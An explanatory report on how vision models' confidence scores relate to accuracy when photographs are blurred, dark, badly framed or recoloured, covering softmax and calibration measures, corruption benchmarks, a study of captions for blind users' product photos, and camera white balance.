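# Do a vision model's confidence scores track correctness when image quality and colour vary?

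## What a confidence score is and what it can promise

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns a single label, a list of labels, or a written description. Most of these models, and the commercial services that run them, also return a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that is meant to indicate how likely the output is to be right. People tend to read a score of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that the output is right.

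Suppose someone photographs a steel kettle on a kitchen counter in daylight, and a classifier (a model that chooses among a fixed list of labels) returns "teapot" with a confidence score of 0.91. That evening, with the lamp off, they take the same picture again. Little more than the outline of the spout is visible, but the classifier returns "teapot" with a score of 0.89. Both labels are wrong, and any model makes mistakes, but it is stranger that the score barely fell when most of the visual evidence was gone. Do confidence scores track correctness when the light, focus or colour of a photograph changes?

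### Where the scores come from

The answer depends partly on which score is meant, since several quite different quantities go by the name.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for every label on its list. A raw score can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. With $K$ labels and raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, label $k$ receives

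$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

and the confidence score is normally the largest of these values. Suppose the list holds only three labels and the daylight photograph produces raw scores of 6.0 for "teapot", 3.5 for "kettle" and 2.0 for "jug". The exponentials are about 403.4, 33.1 and 7.4, which add up to 443.9. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

These numbers can be called probabilities because training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, and in expectation that loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. But real training sets are finite, and a classifier that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still reduce the loss by raising its scores. Moving the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. *On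 Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation of overconfidence but does not claim to have proved the cause. A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident when it is below.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well given phrases match an image and writes no text itself. CLIP converts the image and each phrase into a list of numbers, then computes the cosine similarity between the lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. According to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), it then multiplies each similarity by 100 and applies softmax to the results.

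The multiplication turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. If the similarities are 0.27 for "a photo of a teapot", 0.25 for "a photo of a kettle" and 0.23 for "a photo of a jug", the scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scores also depend on which phrases the user supplies. If the user removes the teapot phrase, the kettle score rises from 0.12 to 0.88, even though the photograph and its similarity to the kettle phrase haven't changed.

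Models that write sentences have other confidence scores, one of which is token probability. These models produce an answer one word piece, or token, at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. Token probability combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.70 and 0.99, the score can be their product, 0.42, or their geometric mean, 0.75, which corrects for the answer's length. Both measure how probable the wording was, which is not quite the probability that the answer is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch", so that each gets a lower score even though either would be right.

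Many commercial models don't give users their token probabilities, but users can ask the model to write a confidence next to its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and this report calls it stated confidence. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) prompted three commercial models this way, asking either for a confidence level or for a range meant to hold the true value 95% of the time. The model generates a reply such as "90%" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure need not come from a separate measure of confidence inside the model.

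Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are "teapot", the score is 0.8. Someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Agreement also measures only consistency, so a model that misreads a spout the same way every time would still score 1.0.

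Commercial image services return a score with each label, but providers define that score differently. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define it as a number from 0 to 100 that indicates "the probability that a given prediction is correct". In their example, a beach photograph scores 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree", so it probably contains water and probably doesn't contain a palm tree. Microsoft's *image analysis transparency note* describes the score as an estimate of a tag's likelihood.

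Google promises less in Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference page for its Vision service, which defines a label's score only as an overall score of the result between 0 and 1. An older "confidence" field is being phased out, and a separate "topicality" field measures relevance. For example, "tower" is more relevant to a picture of the Eiffel Tower than to one with a tall building in the distance, even if a tower is equally certain to be present in both.

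Label scores also don't have to behave like softmax values, which add up to 1. A sample output in Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.5, for a total of 1.2. That makes sense if the service scores each label separately, because a photograph can contain both animals. A score of 0.7 from one service may therefore not be comparable to a 0.7 from another.

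### Two meanings of "tracks correctness"

Someone who says that a score tracks correctness may mean that it is right as a number. Guo and colleagues put the requirement this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

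A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence scores.

Saying that confidence scores track correctness can also mean that correct outputs score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the level of the scores. This is called error detection, and its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set up this test for classifiers. It split their predictions into correct and incorrect, and used the top softmax value only to rank them.

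An example with ten photographs shows how far a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. Suppose two models label all ten, and both get the same seven right.

| | Scores on the seven right labels | Scores on the three wrong labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 each | 0.70 each | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.96 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these ten outputs, since it scores all ten at 0.70 and seven are right. But its scores are useless for finding the mistakes, because any threshold (a score below which the user discards an output or checks it by hand) keeps all ten or rejects all ten. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that, more generally, a model that returns the overall frequency of each label for every image is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

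Model B is badly overconfident. Its confidence averages 0.96 but its accuracy is only 0.70, so anyone who reads its 0.92 as a 92% chance of being right would be misled. But a threshold of 0.95 perfectly separates its right labels from its wrong ones, which makes it by far the better of the two models for deciding which photographs to retake. Its scores would have to be corrected before someone could use them to judge the risk of acting on a single label.

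A model can be poorly calibrated even when its average confidence score matches its accuracy. Suppose it gives five outputs a score of 0.5 and all five are right, then gives another five a score of 0.9 and only two are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, but the model is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second, and the outputs with higher scores are right less often.

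The same cancelling can happen between good and bad pictures. Suppose a model gives ten sharp photographs and ten dark ones a score of 0.70 each, and labels nine of the sharp ones and five of the dark ones correctly. It is right on fourteen of twenty, or 0.70, so its scores are calibrated over the whole set but too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the dark ones. Calibration describes a model on a particular collection of images, and is weak evidence of how reliable the scores are for a photograph from another collection or for a subset of the same one.

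### Why a poor picture need not lower the score

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or calibrate a model and the images it now receives. Ovadia and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, the picture has changed but the right answer is still on the list of labels, as with the kettle in the dark. In the second, the right answer isn't on the list. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the second case with a photograph of a cactus and a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog, so it must label the cactus as one or the other.

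Dark photographs are a shift only for a model that saw few like them in training, so another dim kitchen is not a shift for a model trained on many. Where darkness is new to the model, accuracy will usually fall, and confidence should ideally fall to match. If outputs scored 0.9 were right nine times in ten on sharp photographs but are right only six times in ten on dark ones, the scores on the dark ones should drop to about 0.6.

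Nothing in softmax makes them drop. It shares out a total of 1 among the known labels, and no share goes to "the picture doesn't show enough to tell". What it compares is one label with another. Subtract the same amount from every raw score and the result is unchanged, as the logarithm of the top score makes plain:

$$\log p_{\max} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,z_j - z_{\max}}$$

Only the gaps between the raw scores appear on the right-hand side. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses this relation to argue that softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, which is useful information.

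The kettle example shows this loss. Suppose the raw scores on the dark photograph are 2.0 for "teapot", −0.3 for "kettle" and −1.8 for "jug". Each is about four points lower than in daylight, but the gaps have narrowed by only 0.2. Softmax returns 0.89, and a user who sees only "teapot, 0.89" cannot tell that the raw scores fell. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* instead uses a score based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which keeps the overall size. That quantity is 6.1 for the daylight picture and 2.1 for the dark one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses the same quantity to tell easy images from hard ones when both have a high softmax score.

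Softmax scores can still reflect some of an image's unfamiliarity. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, grant that a softmax layer alone can learn middling values for images between two classes, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, but cannot lower its confidence far from the training data. The layers before it can partly make up for this. Their filters respond most strongly to the features that distinguished the training classes, and an unfamiliar image tends to contain fewer of those features or combine them oddly. The softmax layer then receives weaker signals, which has roughly the effect of multiplying all the raw scores by a number below 1. This narrows the gaps between the scores, whereas subtracting the same amount from each would leave the gaps unchanged. Halving the daylight scores to 3.0, 1.75 and 1.0, for example, lowers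 the confidence in "teapot" from 0.91 to 0.70.

So the confidence score for a dark photograph depends on whether darkness lowers the raw scores together or brings them closer to each other. Pearce and colleagues' argument is about unfamiliar content, such as clothing shown to a network that learned digits, and it may not apply to familiar objects in bad light. A kettle in a dark photograph still has a spout, which may be what raises the teapot score. The effect of darkness can't be worked out from the formula and has to be measured in tests on degraded photographs.

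A clear picture can still get a middling score. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a clear photograph of a cat and a dog. Softmax gives each animal 0.5, but a model that scored each label separately might have given both 0.9.

Unlike classifiers, models that write text can write that a picture is too dark, but nothing guarantees that they will. The probability of each token depends on the words before it as well as on the image, so a common phrase like "a teapot on a kitchen counter" can get a high probability even when the photograph shows very little evidence for it.

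Microsoft warns that light exposure, contrast and image quality might affect accuracy. Some services measure picture quality separately from label confidence. Rekognition, for example, can return scores for brightness, sharpness and contrast. A brightness score records something that the label's own score may have missed, but it doesn't give the chance that "teapot" is right.

### One number for a paragraph

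When a model gives a single label, its confidence score is about whether that label is right. A score for a full description could mean several things. Suppose a model describes the daylight photograph as "A steel teapot stands on a wooden counter beside two lemons, with a window behind it", and attaches a score of 0.8. The sentence makes five claims (the steel, the teapot, the wooden counter, the two lemons and the window), and all but the teapot are correct. If the score means the share of details that are correct, 0.8 is exactly right. If it means the chance that the whole sentence is correct, the description counts as one failure because it contains an error. If it means the chance that the main object is correct, the description also counts as a failure, because the object isn't a teapot.

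The choice matters more for longer descriptions. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent (in real descriptions they often aren't), five claims are all true 77% of the time and ten claims 60% of the time. A longer description can therefore deserve a lower score even when each of its claims is just as likely to be true.

Averaging also hides errors. Suppose a description has thirteen tokens, and twelve of them have a probability of 0.98 while the one that names the object has 0.30. The geometric mean is still 0.89, because the high probabilities of words like articles and prepositions offset the low probability of the only word that matters.

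Services attach a single confidence score to a whole caption. Microsoft's *Overview* of how to generate alt text, the text that a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image, advises accepting only captions above a chosen confidence and suggests 0.4 for version 3.2 of its service. Such a score can help a user decide whether to publish a caption, but it can't show which word to doubt. For printed text, Google Cloud returns separate confidence scores for the page, block, paragraph, word and individual symbol, so a user can find a smudged digit in a phone number.

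Even a perfect score for a description would cover only what the description contains. "A dark kitchen" accurately describes the evening photograph and could deserve a score of 0.99, but it wouldn't help someone who took the picture to find the kettle.

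## Choosing photographs and judging whether a description is correct

To test whether confidence scores track correctness, researchers need photographs bad enough to cause the model to make errors, and someone has to know what the photographs show. The worse a photograph is, the harder it is to tell what it shows. Researchers either degrade good photographs whose contents they already know, or collect bad ones and have people work out what is in them.

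### Damaging good photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures for training and testing classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created a test set called ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images.

| Family | Kinds of damage |
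|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Every damaged copy of a picture keeps the original's label, so nobody has to look at a foggy picture and decide what it shows. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds of damage at five intensities to produce altered pictures whose correct label is still among the options.

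The method's main strength is that it compares each photograph with an altered copy of itself. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 of 100 clean photographs and 62 of their darkened copies. The tester can see which 22 labels went from right to wrong and which 4 went from wrong to right, and can check whether the confidence score fell on those 22 in particular. If the dark photographs had come from other people's kitchens, the fall from 80 to 62 might only mean that those kitchens contained more unusual objects.

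Severity levels don't form a common scale, though. Severity 3 fog and severity 3 brightness share a number and not much else, since fog often hides an object more than brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. For classifier $f$ and damage type $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

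$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

ResNet-50, a later classifier, gets 57% for brightness on this measure, which means it made 57% as many errors as AlexNet. It may well have labelled most of the pictures correctly. The ratio is useful for comparing classifiers but not for testing confidence, because a confidence score of 0.8 has to be compared with the share of labels that are correct. That share should also be reported separately for each kind and severity of damage. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the damage ranges from "negligible to pulverizing", so an average over all 75 combinations could hide the fact that a model is well calibrated on mild damage but very overconfident on severe damage.

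ImageNet-C covers only some of the usual faults in phone photographs. Its 15 corruptions include motion blur and JPEG compression, but not glare, bad framing or rotation. It covers low light only in part. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but a photograph of a kettle in an unlit kitchen is also dark, so a tester would have to darken the picture and then add the noise. A tester can easily crop or rotate a picture, but glare is harder to fake because a white patch painted onto a kettle won't follow the curve of the metal as a real reflection does.

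Testing a single damaged copy of each photograph can also give an unreliable result. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames, each very slightly different from the last. When the frames differed in scale, a small classifier, ResNet-18, changed its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A model's success on one blurred copy is therefore partly luck, and testing several copies with slightly different blur gives a steadier estimate.

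Saving an image can also degrade it. ImageNet-C stores its images as JPEGs, so its noisy images are also lightly compressed. Saving the clean copies the same way keeps the comparison fair.

A more serious worry is that the model may have been trained on the kinds of image damage used to test it. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. Leaving out those exact corruptions may not be enough, since *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) argues that training on altered images that resemble them can also raise benchmark scores significantly. Robustness to one kind of damage doesn't necessarily extend to others either. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with other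 blurs. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so a good result on artificial blur is weak evidence of how the model handles blur from a shaky hand.

### Collecting poor photographs

Real low-quality photographs avoid that problem. Blind photographers have supplied many of them, since they can't check a picture before sending it. Blind people use the phone app VizWiz to send photographs, often with a question, to people who describe them. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five crowdworkers examine each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs. Each worker either described the picture in a sentence or marked its quality as too poor for the content to be recognised, then ticked any faults on a list. A label counted if at least two of the five workers chose it.

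| Label | Share of all photographs | Share of these that were unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | above 14.8% |
| Blur | 41.0% | above 14.8% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstructed | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No faults | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| All photographs | 100% | 14.8% |

Bad framing is the most common fault, but ImageNet-C leaves it out. Poor lighting is rare but does far more harm when it occurs.

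The shares of photographs labelled "bad framing" and "no faults" add up to more than 100%, so at least 4% of the photographs must have carried both labels. This was possible only because two votes were enough for a label. Careful people evidently disagree about whether a picture is badly framed, and occasionally about whether anyone can recognise what's in it.

Faults also come together. Chiu and colleagues measured this with an index that compares how often fault $B$ occurs with and without fault $A$, relative to how often $B$ occurs overall:

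$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}$$

Nearly all pairs of faults were positively associated. Even "too bright" and "too dark" had an index of 0.73, which means that overexposed photographs were about four percentage points more likely than others to also be underexposed. A photograph of a lamp in a dark room, for example, can have both faults. A test that applies one kind of damage at a time never produces such a photograph.

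There is some evidence that artificial damage differs from natural faults in ways that affect software. Chiu and colleagues used five programs to rate the quality of the VizWiz photographs, and the ratings of recognisable and unrecognisable pictures overlapped heavily. Three of the programs were neural networks trained on existing image-quality datasets, most of which consist of artificially distorted pictures. The overlap may be due to the difference between artificial and natural faults. Another possible explanation is that an ugly picture can still be recognisable, in which case a quality rating can't be used to judge recognisability.

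A real poor photograph usually has no clear version to compare it with. If a model misreads a blurred tin, nobody can tell whether it would have read a sharp picture of the same tin correctly. Good and poor photographs in a natural collection may also show different things. A tester can solve both problems by photographing the same objects in good conditions and in bad, as with the kettle by daylight and in the evening. But this is slow, and it covers only the faults that the tester thinks to produce.

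### A test on product photographs

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest example of the natural approach in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They gave four vision-language models 1,859 photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of household products, and checked each caption by hand.

They started from 23,431 VizWiz photographs and kept those in which workers had noticed text and at most two of the five had called the picture unrecognisable. From these they selected a good group, where four or five workers saw no faults, and a poor group, where four or five agreed on a particular fault. They then inspected the pictures by eye and removed anything that wasn't a single packaged product, along with awkward cases such as books, clothing and currency. This left 729 good photographs and 1,696 poor ones.

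Next they recorded the correct product (soup, say), brand and variety for each picture. They looked products up online when unsure, had a second researcher confirm each answer, and dropped any picture whose contents remained uncertain. The poor group shrank to 1,130 pictures during this stage, while the good group stayed at 729. This was a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it probably made the poor group easier than poor photographs are in real life, because pictures the researchers couldn't identify were likely to be hard for the models too.

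The selection also left out photographs of intermediate quality, such as one that two or three workers thought slightly blurred, with nothing else wrong. The results therefore compare clearly good pictures with clearly poor ones.

Garg and colleagues collected 7,436 captions, one per photograph from each model. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right and contained no serious fabrication. The coders accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soda" for "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken, or a 12-pack where the label gave 12 ounces. They didn't know which model had produced a caption or which faults workers had reported.

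Before dividing up the work, the four coders all judged the same 200 captions to see how far they agreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.859. This statistic is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders disagreed about 14% as much as chance would have produced. That is good agreement for a task with so many borderline cases, though it leaves some noise in the results.

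The percentages below are the shares of captions that the coders marked correct.

| Faults in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
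| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Two or more of any kind | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4.1 was nearly always right on good photographs, but wrong on a quarter of the poor ones and almost a third of those with several faults. Confidence that matched its accuracy on the good photographs would have been far too high for the rest.

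Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. GPT-4.1 was correct on 63.6% of the 132 photographs with three faults and 57.3% of the 75 with only blur and rotation. A third fault presumably doesn't help, and because the groups are small and contain different photographs, the six-point gap could easily be chance. The good and poor photographs also differ in the products they show. 45.8% of the good ones showed a rounded label and no large panel of text, against 25.5% of the poor ones. Rounded labels on their own made little difference to GPT-4.1, so this imbalance probably explains little of its fall in accuracy, but there may be other differences that weren't measured.

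Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each model, which estimates how much each fault changes the odds of a correct caption. With each fault set to 1 if present and 0 if absent, the terms for blur and framing in GPT-4.1's equation are

$$\log \text{odds} = 4.11 - 2.78\,(\text{blur}) - 2.50\,(\text{framing}) + 2.04\,(\text{blur} \times \text{framing}) + \dots$$

On a photograph with no faults, the odds of a correct description are about 61 to 1, or 98% accuracy. Blur alone lowers them to 3.8 to 1, or 79%. Garg and colleagues report this as a 93.8% reduction in the odds, which sounds much worse than the equivalent 19-point drop in accuracy.

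Without the last term, which matters when faults combine, the equation would predict an accuracy of 24% for photographs with both blur and bad framing. The positive 2.04 raises the prediction to 70%, close to the 71.1% in the table. A second fault still lowers accuracy, but much less than it would on an otherwise good photograph. Predicting real accuracy by adding up the effects from tests of one fault at a time would therefore give a figure that is much too low here.

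The fault that reduced accuracy most also differed between models. It was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo, whose odds of being correct fell by 91.5%. A table of one model's accuracy by fault therefore can't be used for another model.

The largest gap in this work for testing confidence is that it recorded no confidence scores. It shows how far accuracy fell, but not whether confidence in the captions fell too.

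The prompt discouraged the models from expressing doubt in their captions. It called for direct language, banned vague adjectives, and barred any mention of partly visible objects or "camera artifacts (e.g., blur)". A model that followed these instructions couldn't write that a label was too blurred to read. The captions are therefore poor evidence of how often the models would have warned a user without these instructions.

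The results also can't show much about the effect of lighting. Of the 1,130 poor pictures, only four were judged too dark by four or more workers, and only eight too bright, so Garg and colleagues left lighting out of the regression. Lighting faults were rare partly because they were uncommon to begin with, and partly because they often made a picture unrecognisable, which tended to exclude it under the filter. To test a case like the kettle in the dark, a tester would have to collect dark photographs on purpose or darken good ones. The 729 good photographs would be a natural place to start. Garg and colleagues, who have training in mind, suggest damaging them step by step and keeping the real poor ones for comparison.

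### What counts as a correct description

Judging whether a description is correct takes more decisions than judging a classifier's output, which usually requires only the right label. Those decisions can change whether a model's confidence appears to track correctness, even when its scores and descriptions stay the same.

Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident can depend on how strictly its captions are judged. Suppose a model describes 100 products with an average stated confidence of 0.80. It names the right type of product in 90 captions, the right type and brand in 78, and the right type, brand and variety in 60. If a caption only has to get the type right, the model is underconfident by 10 points. If the brand must also be right, the model is overconfident by only 2 points. If all three must be right, as Garg and colleagues required, it is overconfident by 20 points.

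How strict the rule should be depends on the use. The type is enough for sorting tins from boxes, but someone with an allergy needs the variety. Garg and colleagues chose their three details after surveying 86 blind and low-vision people about what they wanted from captions. Evaluators should fix the rule before looking at the scores and tell the model what its confidence is supposed to cover. If the prompt asks only "how confident are you?", the score may cover only the guess that the object is a can.

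Two photographs in that test show how much the results depend on the rule for judging correctness. Both show the same box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, blurred and turned on its side. All four models failed on the photograph with half of the "M" out of frame, while three succeeded when the whole letter was visible. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini named Mucinex expectorant even in the worse photograph, and failed only because they left out "maximum strength". Under a looser rule, both models would have been right both times, and the change in framing would not have affected their results.

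Splitting a caption into separate statements and marking each one true or false keeps more of this information. Given a blurred can of kidney beans, Gemini described a metal can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup. "Metal can" is true and the rest of the identification is false, so the caption gets some credit even though it gets the contents wrong, which is what the can's owner wanted to know. Long captions can earn a lot of credit this way from easy statements about colour and shape. It helps to mark the important statements separately and to count what the caption left out. As with the teapot caption, someone also has to decide what a single score for the whole caption refers to.

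Captions that decline to name the product need a separate scoring rule. One photograph in the product test shows part of a can of Manwich, a sauce for sloppy joe sandwiches. GPT-4.1 described what "appears to be a tomato-based product" and added that the brand and variety weren't fully visible. Gemini called it Campbell's condensed tomato soup. The coders marked both captions incorrect, which was fair because neither identified the product. But GPT-4.1's caption would have led the user to check the can again, whereas Gemini's might have led them to heat the sauce as soup.

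Counting refusals as errors makes a cautious model look worse than it is, but excluding them lets a model improve its accuracy by refusing anything difficult. Suppose a model names the object in 60 of 100 dark photographs, gets 48 right, and says that the other 40 are too dark. Its accuracy is 80% on the photographs it answered and 48% on all of them. Readers need both figures and the number of refusals. A confidence score attached to a refusal needs separate treatment, because 0.95 next to "the picture is too dark" is presumably about the darkness and not the object's identity.

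Older automatic measures compare a caption's wording with a reference written by a person, but a caption can closely match the reference and still be wrong. If the reference is "a can of Great Value light red kidney beans", the caption "a can of Great Value dark red kidney beans" matches eight of its nine words but names the wrong product. Garg and colleagues also found the references unreliable, because the crowdworkers who wrote them varied in whether they identified products correctly. Other measures compare the caption directly with the image, but a degraded image can distort the measure as well as the caption. A language model can also act as judge, but Garg and colleagues were wary of it accepting near misses such as Coke Zero for Diet Coke.

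A lenient judge distorts the results most on poor photographs. Suppose it marks one in ten incorrect captions as correct. On good photographs, where the model is right 98% of the time, this raises measured accuracy by only 0.2 points. On poor ones, where the model is right 60% of the time, it adds 4 points. The model would then look better calibrated than it is on the photographs where it makes the most mistakes. Human coding is slow (Garg and colleagues spent more than three months on the low-quality images), so a reasonable compromise is to use an automatic judge and check it against people on separate random samples of good and poor photographs.

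In some photographs, nobody can see the correct answer. If the damage is artificial, the tester still knows the answer from the original. For example, when a photograph of a kettle is darkened until it is nearly black, "teapot, 0.89" is still wrong. A test of confidence should include these pictures because a good confidence score should fall furthest on them. They should be reported separately, though, because correct answers on them may be little more than guesses from context.

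Real photographs may have no answer to check against, so researchers usually leave out pictures that people can't recognise, though the cut-off they choose varies. Chiu and colleagues counted a picture as unrecognisable if two out of five workers said it was. *Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022), which describes a system that warns blind users about poor photographs, uses the same cut-off. Garg and colleagues allowed two such votes and excluded a picture at three, although only five of their final photographs had two.

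People's eyesight is also an imperfect guide to what a model could recognise in a photograph, because a dark image file can hold differences in brightness that are too small to notice on a screen but that software can still use. The crowdworkers who judged the VizWiz photographs could zoom, pan and rotate them, but a brightness control might have helped them make out some of the dark ones they gave up on.

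## Varying colour without changing the right answer

Blur, darkness and bad framing all hide part of what a photograph shows, but a change of colour may hide nothing that matters. If the camera gives a steel kettle an orange tint, its outline is as sharp as before and "kettle" is still the right label. The tint also makes the steel look like copper, though, so a model could read the pixels accurately and name the wrong metal.

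Whether recolouring a picture changes the right answer depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests vision-language models with two questions on 469 recoloured images, such as a blue strawberry. A model asked what colour this strawberry is should answer blue, which it can learn only from the picture, but if asked what colour strawberries usually are, it should still answer red, because the picture's colour is irrelevant to that question.

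| Change | Question | Effect on the evidence | What the confidence score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange cast | Is this a kettle? | Almost none | Stay the same if the model is right as often as before |
| Orange cast | Is the kettle steel or copper? | Falsifies it | Fall, unless the model can allow for the cast |
| Greyscale | Is this a tomato? | Removes a little | Fall slightly |
| Greyscale | Is the tomato ripe? | Removes most of it | Fall a long way |

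The first row has a condition because a calibrated score follows the model's accuracy. An orange cast may lower that accuracy even when anyone can still see the kettle.

Falsified colour is harder to reflect in a confidence score than missing colour. A model can detect that a picture is greyscale and lower its confidence about ripeness. But a close-up of a white shirt under a warm lamp can have the same pixels as a close-up of a pale orange shirt in daylight, so any score computed from those pixels would be the same for both. A sheet of white paper in the background would help, since it would look orange under the lamp and white in daylight.

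### How cameras change colour

A camera sensor records red, green and blue values that depend on both the light and the object. White balance compensates for the light. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, describe it as imitating people's ability to see an object as the same colour under any light.

Suppose white paper under a warm lamp gives raw values of 0.80 for red, 0.50 for green and 0.25 for blue. To correct for the lamp, the camera multiplies these by 0.625, 1 and 2, which makes all three 0.50, and the paper looks grey or white. If the camera leaves the values unchanged, as it would in neutral light, the paper looks orange. If it applies the lamp correction to paper in neutral light, values of 0.50 each become 0.31, 0.50 and 1.00, and the paper looks blue.

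Photographers describe the colour of light by its colour temperature in kelvin, which is low for reddish light and high for bluish light. A camera set to 2850 K corrects for the reddish light of a lamp, so its daylight pictures come out blue.

After white balance, the camera adjusts hue, saturation (how vivid the colours are) and contrast to match a style chosen by the manufacturer or user, a step Afifi and Brown call photo-finishing. *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (Afifi, 2021) shows scenes that three camera models render in different colours. Many photo-finishing adjustments are nonlinear, so scaling the red, green and blue values of the finished picture doesn't properly undo a white-balance error.

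Conversion to greyscale replaces the three values with a single brightness. A common formula is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

A red of (200, 0, 0) and a dark green of (0, 102, 0) both convert to a grey of about 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a ripe tomato and an unripe one can end up the same shade.

A tester can isolate colour better by recolouring a single image file than by photographing one object with several phones, because phones differ in other ways too. For *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020), Jackson, Bonner and colleagues took 3,090 photographs of shampoo bottles with five phones. They trained a ResNet34 classifier to recognise which phone had taken a picture, and it was 99.9% accurate. Its accuracy was still 99.2% when they randomised hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training. They suspect that it was detecting fine texture left by each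 phone's image processing.

### What white-balance errors do to accuracy

Afifi and Brown varied the colours of ImageNet's validation images and kept the original labels. They left out 899 greyscale images and made ten versions of each of the others, one for every combination of five colour temperatures (2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K) and two photo-finishing styles. This produced 491,010 images.

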